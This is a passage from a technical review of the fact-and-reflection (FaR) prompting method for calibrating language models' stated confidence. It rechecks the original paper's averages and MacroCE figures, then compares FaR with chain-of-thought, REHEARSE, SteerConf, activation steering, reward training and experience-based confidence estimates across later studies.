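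An averaging error would explain the impossible MacroCE of 106.3 for verbalized confidence. The eight baseline ECEs for token probability add up to 191.1, so their average is 23.9, but the printed average is 27.3, which is 191.1 divided by seven. Dividing by seven also reproduces the other three printed averages for token probability and P(True). If the verbalized averages have the same error, the ECE should be 37.4 instead of 42.7, and the MacroCE should be 93.0 instead of 106.3.

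Even 93.0 is hard to believe. As a mean of two errors, it would put average confidence 86 points higher on wrong answers than on right ones. Elsewhere MacroCE tends to stay just below 50. Si and colleagues obtained values from 39.5 to 47.7 in their tests of temperature scaling, and those in *The Confidence Trap* range from 44.2 to 49.3. Zhao and colleagues define MacroCE as a mean, but some of their values look like the sum of the two errors. For example, self-consistency has a MacroCE of 97.9 under token probability. If that were a mean, right answers would average at most 4.2% confidence and wrong ones at least 95.8%, and ECE would be above 90 instead of the printed 35.9.

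Other MacroCE values cannot be sums. Under P(True), standard prompting has a MacroCE of 41.5 and an ECE of 35.1. ECE cannot exceed the average error per answer. If 41.5 were the sum of the errors on right and wrong answers, that average would be at most 25.0, because 60.3% of answers were right. The only exception would be if accuracy were at least 85% on one dataset and at most 36% on the other. The headline MacroCE may therefore average a sum with a mean. If all the token-probability values are sums and the P(True) values for standard prompting and FaR are means, the corrected figures are 37.7 for standard prompting and 33.7 for FaR, a cut of about 11% instead of 13.9%.

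FaR's ECE for verbalized confidence would be useful to know, because many commercial models offer no other score. The paper does not print it. It does print the average over the eight baselines and another average over the same eight plus FaR, so subtraction should give the missing value. The same subtraction for token probability gives:

$$9 \times 23.5 - 8 \times 27.3 = -6.9$$

An ECE cannot be negative. Correcting the division by seven gives 20.4, which still disagrees with the printed 13.9. For verbalized confidence, the two calculations give 23.8 and 66.5, and neither is reliable. The only remaining evidence is a tally of which score had the lowest error under each method. Verbalized confidence never had the lowest, so its ECE under FaR was presumably above 13.9.

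Nobody can settle these questions by rerunning the main experiment exactly, because text-davinci-003 has been shut down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page dates the shutdown to 4 January 2024, almost eight weeks before Zhao and colleagues posted their first version on 27 February. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* says customers who already ran the model on Microsoft's cloud could keep it until 14 June. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* names gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the replacement, which had similar training but is a different model. The first version of the paper promised the code soon, and the revised one links to a public repository. Anyone with the original outputs could recompute the averages and the MacroCE values without the model.

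## Does FaR beat other ways of eliciting confidence, and does it help newer models?

At least two later papers used FaR as a baseline. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the fuller test in *REHEARSE*, a preprint that proposes a rival method. They measured verbalized confidence, which the headline figures in the original FaR paper did not include.

Fang and colleagues used three datasets: MMLU-Pro (academic questions with ten options), TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems). They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and gpt-oss-20B. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. They tested each model on 500 questions per dataset and repeated this with five random seeds.

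Their version of FaR is a single prompt that asks for relevant facts, then a reflection on "how certain you are", then an answer and a confidence figure. Unlike the original, it does not ask for sources, and its reflection step asks for a judgment of certainty instead of reasoning. The results are therefore better evidence about listing facts first than about the original four prompts.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
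|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 63.5 | 31.1 | 0.641 |
| Five-sample voting | 60.5 | 29.6 | 0.678 |
| FaR | 70.0 | 22.1 | 0.683 |
| Self-check | 63.4 | 21.8 | 0.668 |
| Chain-of-thought | 77.8 | 16.6 | 0.692 |
| REHEARSE | 77.4 | 13.0 | 0.677 |

Five-sample voting measures confidence as the share of five answers that agree. Self-check prompts the model in a second step to judge whether its answer is correct, much like P(True). FaR cut ECE by 29% compared with a direct question, but self-check did about as well. FaR also had the highest AUROC in the main comparison, which did not include chain-of-thought prompting on its own. Fang and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting separately, as a component of their own method, and it beat FaR on all three measures.

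REHEARSE adds a record of past mistakes to chain-of-thought prompting. The model first answers 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and states its confidence each time. On a question with four options, a right answer at 90% confidence earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99% confidence, a right answer earns 60 and a wrong one loses 187. The full record, including the correct answers and remarks such as "You are currently overconfident", then precedes every new question.

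Let $g$ be the chance of a lucky guess, which is 25% with four options. For a stated confidence $p$ and a true chance $q$ of being right, the expected score before scaling is

$$q\log_2\frac{p}{g} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-g}$$

This is highest when $p = q$, so the rule rewards honest reporting. Fang and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that adds or subtracts $p - g$. They claim it rewards honesty too, but its expected value is $(2q-1)(p-g)$, which is highest at maximum confidence whenever $q$ is above one half. ECE was only about one point higher with this rule, so the benefit probably comes from the written record, not the incentive. Most of the improvement over a direct question came from chain-of-thought, since adding the record lowered ECE by only another 3.6 points.

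### Listing facts or working through the problem

The averages hide large differences between datasets. The table gives ECE for each combination.

| Model | Dataset | Direct | FaR | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro | 57.0 | 38.6 | 40.3 |
| | TriviaQA | 19.9 | 8.9 | 15.6 |
| | GSM8K | 83.3 | 40.2 | 13.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | MMLU-Pro | 49.9 | 29.1 | 26.6 |
| | TriviaQA | 16.7 | 16.0 | 15.3 |
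| | GSM8K | 68.9 | 42.8 | 3.5 |
| o3-mini | MMLU-Pro | 17.2 | 17.0 | 17.3 |
| | TriviaQA | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.5 |
| | GSM8K | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | MMLU-Pro | 23.4 | 28.3 | 24.2 |
| | TriviaQA | 23.2 | 25.7 | 26.2 |
| | GSM8K | 1.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 |

Chain-of-thought's lead comes from GSM8K, an arithmetic dataset, where its average ECE was 5.7, compared with 22.4 for FaR and 38.9 for direct questions. On the other two datasets, chain-of-thought and FaR both averaged about 22, and direct questions averaged 27.3.

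The arithmetic result mostly reflects how many answers were correct. The direct prompt asks for an answer and a confidence figure immediately, so Llama and Gemma can't write out a calculation first. Gemma solved 29.8% of the GSM8K problems with this prompt, 55.9% with FaR and 95.4% with chain-of-thought. Its average confidence, estimated as before by adding accuracy and ECE, was about 99% under all three prompts, so ECE fell because more of its answers were correct. School arithmetic problems usually state all the facts needed to solve them, so listing those facts helps less than working through the calculation.

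FaR's best result is with Llama on TriviaQA. ECE fell from 19.9 with the direct question to 8.9 with FaR, and AUROC rose from 0.650 to 0.750. Better answers can't explain these gains, because accuracy was 72.6% with both prompts. Llama's confidence was lower with FaR, and it also separated right answers from wrong ones better. Chain-of-thought reached nearly the same AUROC, 0.733, but its ECE was 6.7 points higher than FaR's.

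FaR had no advantage over chain-of-thought on TriviaQA with the other three models, where its average ECE was 18.0, compared with 17.7 for chain-of-thought. Gemma's ECE on TriviaQA fell by less than a point. On MMLU-Pro it fell by 20.8 points, but accuracy rose by 16.6, so better answers probably account for about four fifths of that drop. FaR seems to have made Llama less confident in general, while Gemma mainly answered more questions correctly.

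### Reasoning models

FaR lowered ECE in all six tests with Llama and Gemma but in only one of six with the reasoning models. That one drop, for o3-mini on MMLU-Pro, was 0.2 points. Average ECE rose from 10.1 to 10.6 for o3-mini, which is too little to matter. For gpt-oss-20B it rose from 15.9 to 19.4, and the increase on each of the three datasets was larger than the variation between seeds would suggest.

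Reasoning models already work through a question before they answer, so a prompt that asks for intermediate steps adds less. Chain-of-thought did not help them either. It raised their average ECE slightly, to 10.5 for o3-mini and 17.9 for gpt-oss-20B. FaR left gpt-oss-20B's average accuracy at 75.3%, so the model's higher ECE with FaR reflects worse confidence scores, not worse answers. The self-check lowered the model's ECE to 14.7 and REHEARSE lowered it to 13.9, so its calibration could be improved.

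Results for a different prompt are similarly split. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared chain-of-thought with a self-reflection prompt, which asks for an answer in one round and an assessment of confidence in the next. The comparison covered eight models and six datasets of mathematics, science, logic and factual questions. By a count of the paper's results, self-reflection lowered ECE in 15 of 18 cases for ordinary models, but in only 4 of 18 for reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). ECE rose most for DeepSeek-R1 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, from 32.4 to 55.1. It also fell sharply in some cases, such as from 18.3 to 7.6 for Skywork-32B on competition mathematics.

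The self-reflection prompt does not ask for facts, so these results are not a test of FaR, but they make it less likely that the result for gpt-oss-20B is specific to FaR's wording. Extra prompting seems to help most when a model has had little training in checking its own work, though ordinary models also started with higher errors and so had more room to improve.

Training a model to reason does not by itself make its confidence reflect the gaps in its knowledge. Zeng and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, on all six datasets, but smaller reasoning models were generally worse calibrated than ordinary ones on factual questions. The smaller reasoning models also rarely declined to answer. Across two factual datasets, two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters left 76 and 63 questions unanswered, while an ordinary model of that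 size left 2,492. FaR raised the ECE of both reasoning models on TriviaQA, even though recalling facts first might be expected to help.

Some recent models have little calibration error for FaR to reduce on easier factual questions. In Meyer and colleagues' small trivia test, the stated confidence of DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had ECEs of 2.9 and 4.8. Neither of the two papers with FaR experiments includes a model released in 2026, so FaR's effect on current models is unknown.

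### Do the words match the model's uncertainty?

FaR makes models express more concerns, and users may pay more attention to these than to a confidence score. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested models for faithfulness, meaning that the wording of an answer reflects how confident the model is. Faithfulness differs from calibration because a model can be faithful and wrong, as long as its wording matches its confidence.

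To estimate internal confidence, Liu and colleagues drew 20 more responses to the same question and had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge how many supported each claim in the answer. Gemini also rated how decisively the answer stated the claim, from 0 to 1. The faithfulness of a response with $N$ claims is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\text{decisiveness}_n - \text{confidence}_n\bigr|$$

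If a model states a date without hedging (decisiveness 1) and 12 of the 20 responses support it (confidence 0.6), faithfulness is 0.6. The overall score, cMFG, averages $F$ with ten levels of confidence weighted equally, so that a model cannot score well just because most questions are easy for it. A perfect score is 1, and a model that never hedges gets 0.5.

Liu and colleagues ran FaR's official code on GPT-4o-Mini, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. They also tested temperature scaling and SAR, which estimates uncertainty from token probabilities and gives more weight to relevant words. All conditions included a basic instruction to express uncertainty. The table gives the range of cMFG across the four models.

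| Dataset | Basic instruction only | Temperature scaling | SAR | FaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts) | 0.52–0.59 | 0.51–0.58 | 0.10–0.13 | 0.17–0.23 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.51–0.62 | 0.47–0.69 | 0.10–0.14 | 0.19–0.24 |
| UMWP (mathematics) | 0.51–0.61 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.11–0.17 | 0.19–0.29 |
| MMLU (academic) | 0.53–0.59 | 0.59–0.66 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.19–0.24 |

cMFG was lower with FaR than with the basic instruction alone in all 16 combinations, averaging 0.22 compared with 0.56. Liu and colleagues conclude that methods designed to match confidence to accuracy can damage faithfulness. This could happen with FaR if the model expresses doubt about an answer that it would repeat every time. The doubt might still be justified, since a model can repeat the same error. In Meyer and colleagues' test, DeepSeek Flash gave nine wrong answers, and it repeated four of them in all three further samples.

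But the scores are suspiciously low. The worst possible model would sound certain whenever its confidence was below one half and completely unsure whenever it was above. The gap between its confidence and how certain it sounded would average 0.75, which the formula converts to a cMFG of 0.25. Fourteen of the 16 FaR scores are below that. This is possible only if some confidence levels had no answers or the calculation departed from the definition, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

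SAR does not change the wording of an answer, so it could lower faithfulness only by changing the confidence values the wording is compared with. If FaR's results also used different confidence values, the drop in faithfulness does not show that FaR's wording is less faithful. A better test would keep the 20-sample measure of confidence and change only the prompt.

Other prompts did better on a related test with three factual datasets. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o-Mini's average cMFG from 0.57 to 0.65. None of the 12 strategies Liu and colleagues tried caused a drop close to the one they report for FaR.

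### Alternatives that need more access

Some alternatives to FaR also need only prompts. In an early one, from a 2023 paper by Katherine Tian and colleagues, the model gives several candidate answers before scoring them. Meyer and colleagues cite the same paper for the finding that stated confidence can be more reliable than token probabilities in models trained to follow instructions. SteerConf, published in 2025, collects confidence scores under prompts ranging from very cautious to very confident, then combines them.

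Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared SteerConf with a method that changes the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They trained a linear predictor to estimate from these activations how likely the model is to solve a problem. They then added a vector to the activations to raise or lower the model's stated confidence, adjusting the strength for each question to match the predictor's estimate. The method works because the activations contain information about likely success that the stated confidence does not reflect. The directions in the activations for accuracy and stated confidence were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

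Miao and Ungar also warn that asking a model to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same prompt makes these directions point in opposite ways. The warning may not apply to FaR, because their combined prompt asks for the rating before the solution, while FaR has the model list facts and reason first.

Training can change a model's stated confidence more directly. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded a model with $2p - p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one, where $p$ is its stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is $2pq - p^2$, which is highest at $p = q$. The expected reward also grows with $q$, so it encourages better answers.

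Researchers can also train a separate program to judge a model's answers, without changing the model. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) did this for six open reasoning models in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, training on questions from ten datasets and testing on questions from six others. The best-calibrated program used both the text of the reasoning and how it divides into steps.

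The table compares each method with the model's stated confidence in the same test. The tests used different models and questions, so a lower figure in one row does not mean that its method is better than the method in another row.

| Method | What it needs | Test | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaR | a longer prompt | four models, three datasets | 31.1 | 22.1 |
| SteerConf | several prompts per question | mathematics, Llama / Mistral / Qwen | 14.9 / 35.1 / 36.0 | 46.3 / 24.3 / 19.5 |
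| Steering activations | access to activations, marked answers | as for SteerConf | 14.9 / 35.1 / 36.0 | 3.7 / 3.3 / 10.7 |
| Temperature scaling | marked answers | five factual datasets | 35.7 | 18.5 |
| Training the model | access to weights, marked answers | as for temperature scaling | 35.7 | 3.6 |
| Training a separate program | reasoning text, marked answers | six reasoning models | 27.9 | 14.8 |

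General-purpose prompts can be unreliable. SteerConf nearly halved ECE for Qwen but tripled it for Llama. Steering activations improved all three models, but the models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and the method used 50 confidence samples per question. A system with access to activations could also use the predictor's estimate directly, without having the model state it.

The trained model distinguished between better and worse answers, so uniformly low confidence can't fully explain its low ECE. In a separate evaluation, Guo and colleagues report accuracy of 35.8% and a Brier score (the mean squared gap between confidence and correctness) of 0.166, whereas giving every answer the same confidence could achieve 0.230 at best. In the main comparison, the share of wrong answers with confidence above 50% fell from 88.5% to 3.2% after training. P(True), which needs no training,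 reduced it to 39.7% but left ECE at 34.0.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that the separate program for reasoning models was much better calibrated than stated confidence but only modestly better at picking out errors. Its AUROC was 0.670, compared with 0.603 for stated confidence.

Users of closed models cannot change the weights or read the activations, but they may have a record of which past answers were right. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used such records for four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each new task, the system finds the 50 most similar past tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence and calculates the share it got right. The model then reads these records and restates its confidence, and the system averages that figure with the share. In 23 of 24 comparisons, AUROC was at least as high as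 with ten-sample voting, at a tenth of the cost of generating answers. ECE was also much lower. The tests included programming and multi-step computer tasks, where it is hard to tell whether two outputs agree.

FaR needs no such record, so it is easier to apply to a new kind of question. Without one, however, it cannot correct a consistent error, such as stating 90% confidence on tasks where the model is right 60% of the time. A model could combine the two approaches by listing facts before it answers and then adjusting its confidence based on past results. Zhang and colleagues did not include FaR in their comparison.
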